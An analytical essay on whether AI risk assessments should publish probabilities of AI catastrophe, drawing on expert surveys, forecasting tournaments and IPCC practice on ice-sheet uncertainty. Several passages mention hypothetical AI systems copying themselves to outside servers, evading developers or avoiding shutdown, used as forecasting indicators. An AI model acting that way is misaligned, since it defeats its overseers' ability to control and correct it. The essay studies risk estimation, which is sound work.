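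The early proof is also a problem for the alternative Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable and meaningful than forecasts of extinction, because a forecaster can build up a record. That is true, but the record so far isn't very good. They add that a milestone may be easy to check only because someone has defined it narrowly. In 2024 they agreed with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. But the definition relied on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought it too narrow to mean much for policy.

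### Weighting experts by their answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a form of structured expert judgement, often called the classical model, that uses precise rules to weight experts by their answers to test questions. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

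If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between the low and high values, split evenly around the middle value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions by giving a range. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, four fall in its lower part and five in its upper part, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. For the second, two true values fall below the range, three in its lower part, two in its upper part and three above it, which gives a score of about 0.014. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get almost 50 times as much weight as the second.

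A second score rewards narrow ranges, since experts could otherwise avoid being wrong by giving very wide ones. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the expert's calibration is too poor. Researchers have used the method to estimate quantities such as the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level.

For AI catastrophe, the choice of test questions could decide the result. Testing forecasters on questions like the four AI achievements above would probably favour domain experts, and therefore the AI experts' higher estimate of extinction. Testing them on all 38 questions would give domain experts little or no advantage over superforecasters. The organisers would need to agree on the questions before seeing how each choice affected the estimate.

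The method also relies on skill carrying over from the test questions to the real one. That is easier to believe when an expert on ice sheets estimates past melting and then future melting. An AI expert could answer questions about benchmarks, cybercrime losses and the cost of computing without showing any ability to predict how governments would respond to a dangerous system. Since accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to beliefs about risk, weighting by accuracy would not have consistently raised or lowered the catastrophe estimate.

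Cooke's method could identify experts who are systematically overconfident about AI. An assessment could then give their estimates less prominence, but it couldn't treat the other experts' estimates as validated.

### Indicators agreed in advance

Experts can make a distant forecast easier to test by saying beforehand what would change their minds. A conditional tree links the outcome of interest to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drew 75 questions about such events from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

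Imagine an expert who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that, within three years, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and evade its developers for a month. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 15%. If it didn't, she would have to lower her estimate to 2.5% to be consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. After three years, anyone can check whether the event occurred and whether she changed her estimate as she said she would.

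Having experts say in advance how an event would change their estimates doesn't show whether a given response, such as 15%, is right. But it makes the forecast more than a feeling, and it shows which events experts on opposite sides would interpret differently. If sceptics and worried experts both said in advance that the same event would raise their estimates, neither group could easily dismiss that event later.

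Bengio and colleagues write that for loss of control to occur, AI systems would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and access to places where they could do harm. An assessment could track at least one indicator for each condition. If it tracked only capabilities, it would miss a change in how much access companies give their systems.

Smaller disasters are another possible indicator. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Those estimates are as hard to check as human ones, but the forecasts of smaller losses are easier to check.

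The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts when an AI-driven event might kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Assuming that this happens by 2050, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. The experts most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Harford suggests that we may be able to learn something about larger risks from such losses. Scientists use small asteroid strikes to study the risk of large ones, but both happen through the same physical process. A software error that shuts down a power grid may have little in common with an AI system that deliberately escapes control. A rise in grid failures would therefore be good evidence about future grid failures but weaker evidence about extinction.

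Indicators also need careful wording. The median LEAP expert gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. The forecasters may still have been right about governments' willingness to intervene.

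Some disagreements may persist whatever the indicators show. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the tournament, in which the institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk over the next century. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the participants' disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. If people disagree about how well societies generally cope with new dangers, a benchmark result in 2028 is unlikely to make them agree about AI risk.

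Sceptics of catastrophe estimates can also commit to indicators. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities but offer predictions that would test whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and hope this will provide early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. An assessment could print these predictions next to those of more worried experts and revisit both in its next edition.

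### Whether policy needs a number anyway

In her FAQ, Grace replies to critics of her survey that governments can't avoid guessing about the future. She argues that deciding to rush or regulate a technology is a large bet on the size of its benefits and harms, even if nobody states the probabilities. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

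Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the measure, the expected benefit is half of *p* times $10 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that weighs costs and benefits this way and rejects the measure is acting as if *p* were below 0.2%, even if it has never discussed a probability.

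The calculation also shows that the government may not need a precise estimate, and that unreliable estimates do the most harm when the proposed policy is expensive. Estimates of 0.5% and 5% both support the measure, so it doesn't matter which is right. For a measure that costs 20 times as much, the threshold would be 4%, and the decision would depend on which estimate the government used.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid the problem by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented on the essay that policies should also help if the risk is high. The same reader objected to their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, since they had just argued that nobody can estimate that risk reliably. I think this objection is right. We can compare two risks without knowing the size of either, but we still need evidence about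 what causes them.

Grace's argument shows that governments need to make judgements about the risk, but not that AI researchers' estimates are good enough to guide them. Her claim that those estimates would often beat a policymaker's guess is plausible for the pace of AI progress, which researchers observe closely, although their forecasts of it have been poor. Neither researchers nor policymakers have a track record of estimating the chance of extinction, so we can't compare them on that question.

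### Evidence of opinion and evidence about the world

Grace's other reply is stronger. Researchers' answers are evidence of what researchers think, whether or not they are good forecasts, so they can refute the assumption that nobody in the field is worried.

A survey of expert forecasts works like an opinion poll. A well-conducted poll can establish that 60% of voters expect a recession, even if voters are bad at predicting recessions. Readers can check the poll by examining its sample and questions, but to check the voters' prediction they have to wait and see whether a recession happens.

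As evidence of opinion, the AI Impacts survey supports the statement that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Researchers can verify this statement without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe. Its problems are non-response and question wording, and better surveys could reduce both. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that aggregate survey numbers mislead policymakers, but their warning concerns readers who mistake the opinion for a measurement of the risk. That is a good reason to explain the difference, but it doesn't make the statement about opinion false.

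Expert opinion can also be evidence about the world, if experts would probably answer differently in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose the median estimate would reach 5% in 60% of the worlds where AI is very dangerous and in 40% of those where it isn't. Learning that the median had reached 5% would then raise the odds that AI is very dangerous by a factor of 1.5. If the median would reach 5% equally often in both kinds of world, we would learn nothing about the danger from it. Nobody knows the real proportions, and we can't get them from the tournament's short-term results.

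On this second reading, an assessment could state only that many experts consider a catastrophe possible enough to take seriously, that they give reasons others can examine, and that the available evidence can't distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance. Most of the support for this weak claim would have to come from the experts' reasons, such as what AI systems do in tests and how much access people give them. Grace herself treats the survey's forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks the better response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem rather than action on the exact numbers.

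Stating in an assessment that "the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%" would treat the survey result as a validated forecast. That would require evidence that the respondents or the survey method can accurately estimate the probability of events of this kind. No such evidence exists for the 5% figure or for the superforecasters' 0.38%.

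## How climate assessments handle expert judgement

The IPCC had to handle weakly supported probabilities long before the AI panels did, and it made mistakes. Its 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change warned that rain-fed crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The IPCC gave this "high confidence", which then meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council's outside review, *Climate change assessments*, traced the warning to a few unpublished studies. The reviewers added that "up to 50%" covers any fall of 50% or less, so the statement could hardly turn out false.

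Other statements were even vaguer. For example, the authors had "very high confidence" that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions, but they didn't specify which impacts or when. The reviewers recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and always explaining where the probabilities came from.

### Confidence and likelihood

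A few months later the IPCC adopted much of this advice in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which set out two scales.

Confidence is a grade for how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Each level corresponded to a probability under the 2007 rules, but under the new rules, confidence should not be interpreted that way. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and should explain their reasons for doing so.

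If evidence and agreement are both weak, authors rate each but give no confidence level. Governments have approved such statements. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, for example, reports "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans have contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica.

Likelihood is the probability of an event or outcome, expressed in one of seven standard phrases. They range from "virtually certain" (99–100%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), and include "likely" (66–100%), "unlikely" (0–33%) and "very unlikely" (0–10%). Authors may derive a likelihood from statistics, from models or from expert elicitation, so the rules don't exclude a probability just because it comes from judgement.

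The InterAcademy Council had asked why anyone needs both a confidence scale and a likelihood scale. With a pair of fair dice, it is simpler to call two sixes extremely unlikely than to express very high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues responded by advising authors to state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, in which case they don't need to mention the confidence. In practice the IPCC has been less strict. Its 2021 summary states with medium confidence that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950.

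### The rules applied to extinction from AI

An assessment team that wanted to rate the statement "AI causes human extinction by 2100" would first have to define the outcome. For "extinction", the team could use the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors. It would also need a rule for when AI counts as the cause, which it could write.

Next they would rate the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues list mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models and expert judgement as kinds of evidence. The evidence on extinction from AI consists of theoretical arguments, tests of how AI systems behave, and surveys of experts. There are no data on the outcome and no model that yields a probability. The fair rating is "limited". Further surveys would do little to raise it, because evidence is most robust when several independent lines agree, and researchers who have read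 the same arguments are not independent of one another.

Agreement is low. The tournament's four groups had medians between 0.38% and 4.75%, and opinions within the groups varied much more than that.

With limited evidence and low agreement, the authors would have to report only those two ratings. The guidance note's criteria for different states of knowledge support the same conclusion. Authors need high confidence to give a full probability distribution or the probability of an event. Where the processes are "poorly known or not amenable to measurement", they assign no confidence level and explain what the outcome depends on, which indicators matter and how these are related. The UN Panel's brief on loss of control, which discusses the danger without a probability, comes close to meeting this last criterion.

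The IPCC guidance note mentions "a formal quantitative survey of expert views" as a source of probability distributions, but assessment authors must still have high confidence in the distribution, and commissioning a survey doesn't provide that. Even the IPCC's looser recent practice of combining likelihoods with medium confidence would not justify including an expert probability estimate of AI catastrophe.

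The rules don't support leaving extinction out either. Because risk depends on both probability and consequence, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to cover low-probability, high-consequence outcomes, using numbers where possible and words otherwise.

Even if the rules allowed a likelihood, the standard phrases would hide most of what experts disagree about. Estimates of 0.38% and 4.75% both count as "very unlikely", as do the LEAP experts' 2% and 10% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The bottom category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both 0.9% and the public's answer of 1 in 30 million. These categories suit findings about rainfall or temperature, where authors mostly want to say what will probably happen, but they are too coarse for an outcome that would be alarming at 1%.

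### How readers understand "very unlikely"

Readers often interpret the phrases differently from how the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the phrase was meant to convey. Some saw only the phrase, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range printed next to the phrase.

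| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate, phrase alone or with table | Median estimate, range printed in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely", which was more than three times the maximum the IPCC intended for "very unlikely". The table of definitions helped only a little. Readers also differed widely. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

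Clumsy sentences probably explain little of the high estimates for the negative phrases. The researchers had rewritten four of the six sentences, in one case to state that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent, but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of readers' estimates outside the IPCC's definition from 53% to 41%. Budescu (2016) told an IPCC meeting in Oslo that a further study, published in 2014, had also found the combined format highly beneficial. Even with the range printed, the typical reader in the first experiment gave 17% for an event described as less than 10% likely.

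The wording of a probability also affects what readers infer about the scientists who give it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025). In one experiment, 481 people took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. But 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to explain the statements, people gave reasons why the event would not happen if it was called "unlikely", and reasons why it would if it was called "a small possibility". A numerical range of 10–33% had a similar effect to the positive phrase.

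Experts disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe, so a reader who infers disagreement from "unlikely" would be right, but readers shouldn't have to infer it from an adjective. "Very unlikely" could lead one official to think the chance is one in three and another to think the authors have dismissed the danger. If an assessment mentions the estimates at all, it should print the numbers and describe the disagreement separately.

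### Ice sheets and sea level

The closest precedent for AI catastrophe in climate assessment is ice-sheet collapse. It would be disastrous, and scientists understand the process poorly. The IPCC has changed how it treats ice-sheet collapse over several reports.

Ice sheets lose ice when the surface melts and when glaciers carry ice into the sea. Glaciers can speed up if the floating ice shelves that hold them back break apart. Glaciers on the Antarctic Peninsula did so after a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated in early 2002. The models available for the 2007 report could reproduce neither the break-up nor its effect on the glaciers. The Antarctic Environments Portal still describes the Antarctic ice sheet as the largest source of uncertainty in sea-level projections, although it has contributed less to past sea-level rise than Greenland or mountain glaciers.

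In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, depending on emissions. It stated in the heading above these figures that they excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and in the text below that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in proportion to temperature. It could not rule out still larger values, but considered understanding of the process "too limited" to assign them a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. Later that year, *Projected climate change and its impacts*, part of the IPCC's synthesis report, warned more plainly that the top of the range for each emissions scenario was not an upper bound.

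By the standards of the 2010 guidance note, the authors were right not to give a likelihood. But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the result misled policymakers, because people anchor on the numbers in a summary. In excerpts that Grist published, they pointed out that the new report's upper figure for sea level was lower than the 2001 report's, even though recent observations had made the ice sheets look less stable. The new figures left out the poorly understood part of the risk, so the total looked smaller and more certain. They also noted that the authors could have used expert elicitation where the models failed.

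They compared this with the ozone hole. Until 1985, assessments relied on models that left out chemical reactions most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to cause the severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues, several of whom had led work on the 2007 report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that it was misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. They had a point, since the table heading stated the exclusion and the text warned that "larger values cannot be excluded". But a planner who needs a height for a sea wall can only use the 59 centimetre figure, because the warning didn't include a number.

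An AI assessment could easily produce the same imbalance. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a number for AI's future electricity use but none for loss of control, so readers may come away with a firmer impression of the electricity use than of the risk.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents to understand why the IPCC's 2007 assessment gave no projection for West Antarctica. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, they concluded that new information was only part of the reason, and that the selection of the writing groups and the way their members worked together also contributed. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) see the case as an example of scientists "erring on the side of least drama", which they attribute partly to norms such as restraint and moderation. If they are right, a group that negotiates a probability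 of AI catastrophe may settle on one that is too low.

The InterAcademy Council cited evidence that informal attempts to reach consensus give less weight to extreme outcomes than formal elicitation does, and recommended formal elicitation for key results where practical. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion.

### The elicitations and the 2021 sentence

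For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013), the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall asked about a dozen specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, and weighted the answers by Cooke's method. The combined answers had a median of 29 centimetres and gave a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres. With the other causes of sea-level rise added, a total of more than a metre was conceivable.

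The IPCC's report of the same year went further than its 2007 report but did not adopt these figures. It stated with medium confidence that a collapse of the vulnerable parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century.

In 2019 Bamber and Aspinall published a larger study with Oppenheimer, Robert Kopp and Cooke, based on workshops with 22 experts in the United States and Europe. The experts estimated snowfall, meltwater and the discharge of ice into the sea separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, rather than estimating total sea-level rise. They did this for warming of 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The researchers then combined the answers, allowing for the possibility that several processes would accelerate together.

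For 2°C of warming, the median contribution of the ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 81. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres. Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers brought the 95th percentile for 5°C to more than two metres. The experts' uncertainty had grown since the earlier IPCC report, because research had revealed more ways the ice could become unstable. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues later used structured expert judgement to examine which processes cause the uncertainty, in *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*.

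The IPCC's 2021 report used the 2019 elicitation but kept it apart from the main projection. That projection was a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence, and it included only processes that the authors thought they could project reasonably well. For the rest, the chapter behind the summary drew on the elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. Governments then approved a separate sentence, labelled "low confidence", about a rise above the likely range. Such a rise, "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, listed this sentence among its three main impressions of the report's findings on sea level.

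This sentence shows that elicited judgement can influence a text that governments approve line by line. It is the obvious model for a sentence about AI, but the elicitation contributes something different in the two cases. In the 2019 study, the experts gave at least a 5% chance to a rise of more than two metres in a very hot world. The IPCC took the height from them but not the probability, and stated only that about two metres is possible. That is still useful, because an engineer can design for two metres.

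Experts aren't needed to estimate how bad human extinction from AI would be, so an elicitation would add only its probability, which is the kind of number the IPCC left out. The sentence "Human extinction from AI cannot be ruled out" would follow the approved wording closely, but governments would learn almost nothing from it.

A figure in the 2021 summary offers slightly more support for printing probabilities. It includes a dashed line for the 83rd percentile of projections that include the poorly understood ice processes. According to the caption, the line is not part of the likely range because confidence in those projections is low. So the IPCC has shown governments a percentile that partly depends on elicited judgement, clearly separated from its own assessed range.

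### Probabilities for human choices

The approved sentence assumes very high emissions but leaves open how likely they are. Leaving that open is a long-standing IPCC policy. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) describes worlds with different populations, economies and technologies, and states that all the scenarios "should be considered equally sound". None of them included new climate policies.

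In 2001 the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by the end of the century. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal Nature that officials could not plan around the range without knowing how likely 5.8°C was. He argued that if the experts declined to give probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, which nobody can measure. They thought subjective probabilities would only hide this uncertainty behind spurious expert opinion.

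The IPCC has mostly followed Grübler and Nakicenovic. According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, all the IPCC's working groups relied on scenarios without probabilities in 2007. The InterAcademy Council also considered likelihoods unsuitable for results that depend heavily on models of human choice. It preferred sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary the main assumptions and show how the result changes.

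Schneider's prediction came true, however. Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally probable and published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming. Many later studies and news reports presented a scenario with extremely high emissions as what would happen without new policies, and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that this was misleading. In 2021 the IPCC noted in its full report that recent changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions improbable, but it still gave no numerical probability.

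The argument from human choice does not rule out all such probabilities, since elections depend entirely on human choices and pollsters forecast them with some success. The argument is more convincing when the forecast's readers are the people whose choices determine the outcome. A government that asks how likely an AI catastrophe is, for example, may be able to make it less likely. This is a reason to make the probabilities conditional on what governments do. Schneider's argument is still a reason to give readers some probabilities.

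Conditional estimates are harder to construct for AI than for sea level. Bamber and his colleagues could fix the amount of warming and then ask what the ice would do, since policy affects ice only through the climate. With AI, the outcome depends at every stage on what developers build and release, how much access companies give it, and how governments react to each accident. The LEAP survey specified the pace of AI progress but not the policy response, while the Delphi study specified two policy responses but not the pace. A panel could combine the two approaches and ask for four estimates of the same event, such as its probability under rapid progress with no new safeguards.

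### What ice experts know that AI experts don't

The climate precedent would be a strong argument for publishing elicited probabilities of AI catastrophe if AI researchers could predict their subject as well as glaciologists can predict theirs. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, who helped develop expert elicitation, distinguishes between topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions and topics on which nobody does. He also considers qualitative language inadequate on its own. For AI, his distinction is a reason to leave probabilities out of an assessment, but leaving them out would mean relying on the qualitative language he considers inadequate.

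Glaciologists use their judgement to fill gaps in a physical model. They know how much ice there is, including enough in West Antarctica to raise the sea by about five metres, and satellites show how fast it is moving. During the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago, the sea was probably 4 to 6 metres higher than in the twentieth century. An expert who predicted a 20-metre rise by 2100 would contradict all of this evidence. No comparable evidence limits how high or low an estimate of extinction from AI can reasonably be.

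Breaking the question into parts also helps more with ice sheets than with AI catastrophe, because the ice sheets' contributions to sea level are added together, while the probabilities of the steps towards a catastrophe are multiplied. If estimates for three regions of ice are each wrong by 10 centimetres, the total is wrong by at most 30. Suppose that experts estimate the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe. They put the chance that AI systems gain the necessary capabilities at 20% to 60%, the chance that such systems would use them against people at 10% to 30%, and the chance that they get enough access to cause a catastrophe at 5% to 15%, each assuming the previous step. The lowest answers give 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%, and the highest give 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 2.7%, so a threefold difference at each step becomes a 27-fold difference in the final estimate.

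The two fields differ partly in degree. Ice experts were also judging processes that their models couldn't reproduce, and better research made them less certain. AI researchers have some relevant observations, such as how systems behave in tests. But the IPCC had a physical theory, satellite records, a past case and a carefully run elicitation, and its approved sentence still gave no probability for a two-metre rise. An assessment that adopted a probability of human extinction from AI as its own finding would go further than the IPCC did, on much weaker evidence.

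## What it means to report a range without endorsing it

An assessment can report other people's probability estimates, usually as a range, without adopting one of its own. People use sentences like "Estimates range from 1% to 10%" for three different purposes, one of which is to make a claim about the risk itself, even though the wording commits nobody to a single figure.

### Three things people call a range

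Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Reporting that their estimates range from 0.01% to 60% describes the experts, and anyone can check it by reading their answers. Adding more experts can widen this range but can't narrow it. In a survey of thousands, the answers will probably run from about 0% to about 100%, so careful organisers also publish the range of the middle half of answers.

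If two more teams each questioned five other experts and got the same five answers, all three studies would have a median of 5%. They would appear to agree perfectly in a table of medians, even though the highest answer in each study is 6,000 times the lowest. The familiar range of about 1% to 10% is also a spread of medians. It shows how much the median varies with the group, the event or the wording, but leaves out most of the disagreement between individuals.

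An assessor can also have a range of their own. If they can't settle on one figure, they might say that the probability is between 1% and 10%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. This is a claim about the world, and it affects which policies they should support. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%, the assessor should support it. If the threshold is 20%, they should oppose it, and if it is 4%, their range doesn't settle the question. The assessor must also think that the experts who said 0.01% and 60% are wrong. Someone who only reports the five answers doesn't have to judge either expert wrong.

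Editing can easily turn a reported range into an endorsed one. "Estimates of the risk range from 1% to 10%" describes published research. If an editor shortened it to "The risk ranges from 1% to 10%", the assessment's authors would have to defend both figures.

### Turning five answers into one

Readers often want a single figure, and there are several defensible ways to calculate one. The median of the five answers is 5%, the mean is 17.2%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.8%.

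A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the five answers become odds of about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0288. This corresponds to a probability of 0.0288 ÷ 1.0288, or 2.8%.

The mean is right for a reader who thinks that exactly one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by the ratio of their odds, so the step from 0.01% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 50%. That makes sense if a person who says 0.01% has far stronger evidence of safety than one who says 1%. The median requires neither assumption, but it describes only the middle of the group.

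The methods also differ in how much extreme answers affect them. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the median and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.1%. If the highest were 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 23.2% and the geometric mean of odds to 4.0%. A single answer of exactly 0% would reduce the geometric mean of odds to zero, whatever the other answers were. This matters for catastrophe surveys because some people who answer 0% probably mean "very small".

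If a measure is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 4%, a government using the median or the mean would adopt it, but one using the geometric mean of odds would not. Authors who print one summary without the individual answers are therefore making a substantive choice, even if they attribute the whole statement to someone else.

### Whether discussion narrows the spread

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether experts are so far apart because they haven't listened to one another. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, who had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Nine of the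 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

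| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap narrowed a little, but discussion may not be the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk that spring. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

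Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best short-term tests the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

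The groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The concerned median was only a third higher on that question, but about 170 times higher for an existential catastrophe by 2100. An assessment could make experts look deeply divided or fairly united, depending on which of these results it included.

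A single number would describe these 22 people's estimates badly. Because the two groups' answers don't overlap, the median of all 22 is halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest. At the end of the project that was 2.2%, a figure no participant gave. The mean was 12.1%, which is also outside the usual range of either group.

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how divided AI experts are in general. It is better evidence that disagreement persists after careful discussion. If a panel of people who disagreed this much settled on one probability, they would more likely have bargained their way to it than persuaded each other.

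However, people who give different probabilities can still give the same advice. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought a 1% chance that most of humanity dies should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. A panel might therefore agree that the danger deserves attention without agreeing on how probable it is.

### How the AI assessments treat likelihood

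The International AI Safety Report has described expert opinion on loss of control in words rather than numbers since it began. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio's team wrote that some experts find loss of control implausible, others find it likely, and some see it as a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because of its severity. They explained that they went no further because researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and although expert opinion could offer some guidance, it "cannot replace research".

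The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the three positions but changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Readers can't tell whether the writers thought opinion had shifted or preferred a different adjective. If the middle position had been "about 1%" in one edition and "about 5%" in the next, readers would at least have known to ask why the estimate had risen.

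These verbal descriptions have a selection problem of their own, since "some" could mean 2% of experts or 40%. Surveys can help show how many hold each view. The median answer to Grace and colleagues' general extinction question was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least three-quarters of respondents answered 24% or less. That question covered extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, so it doesn't measure belief in loss of control within several years. But the answers suggest that only a minority think a disaster is likely, which readers can't learn from a list of three positions.

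Bengio and colleagues added numerical forecasts to the 2026 edition, mostly in the section on capabilities. They report that experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. They also cite a pilot study of whether AI could progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

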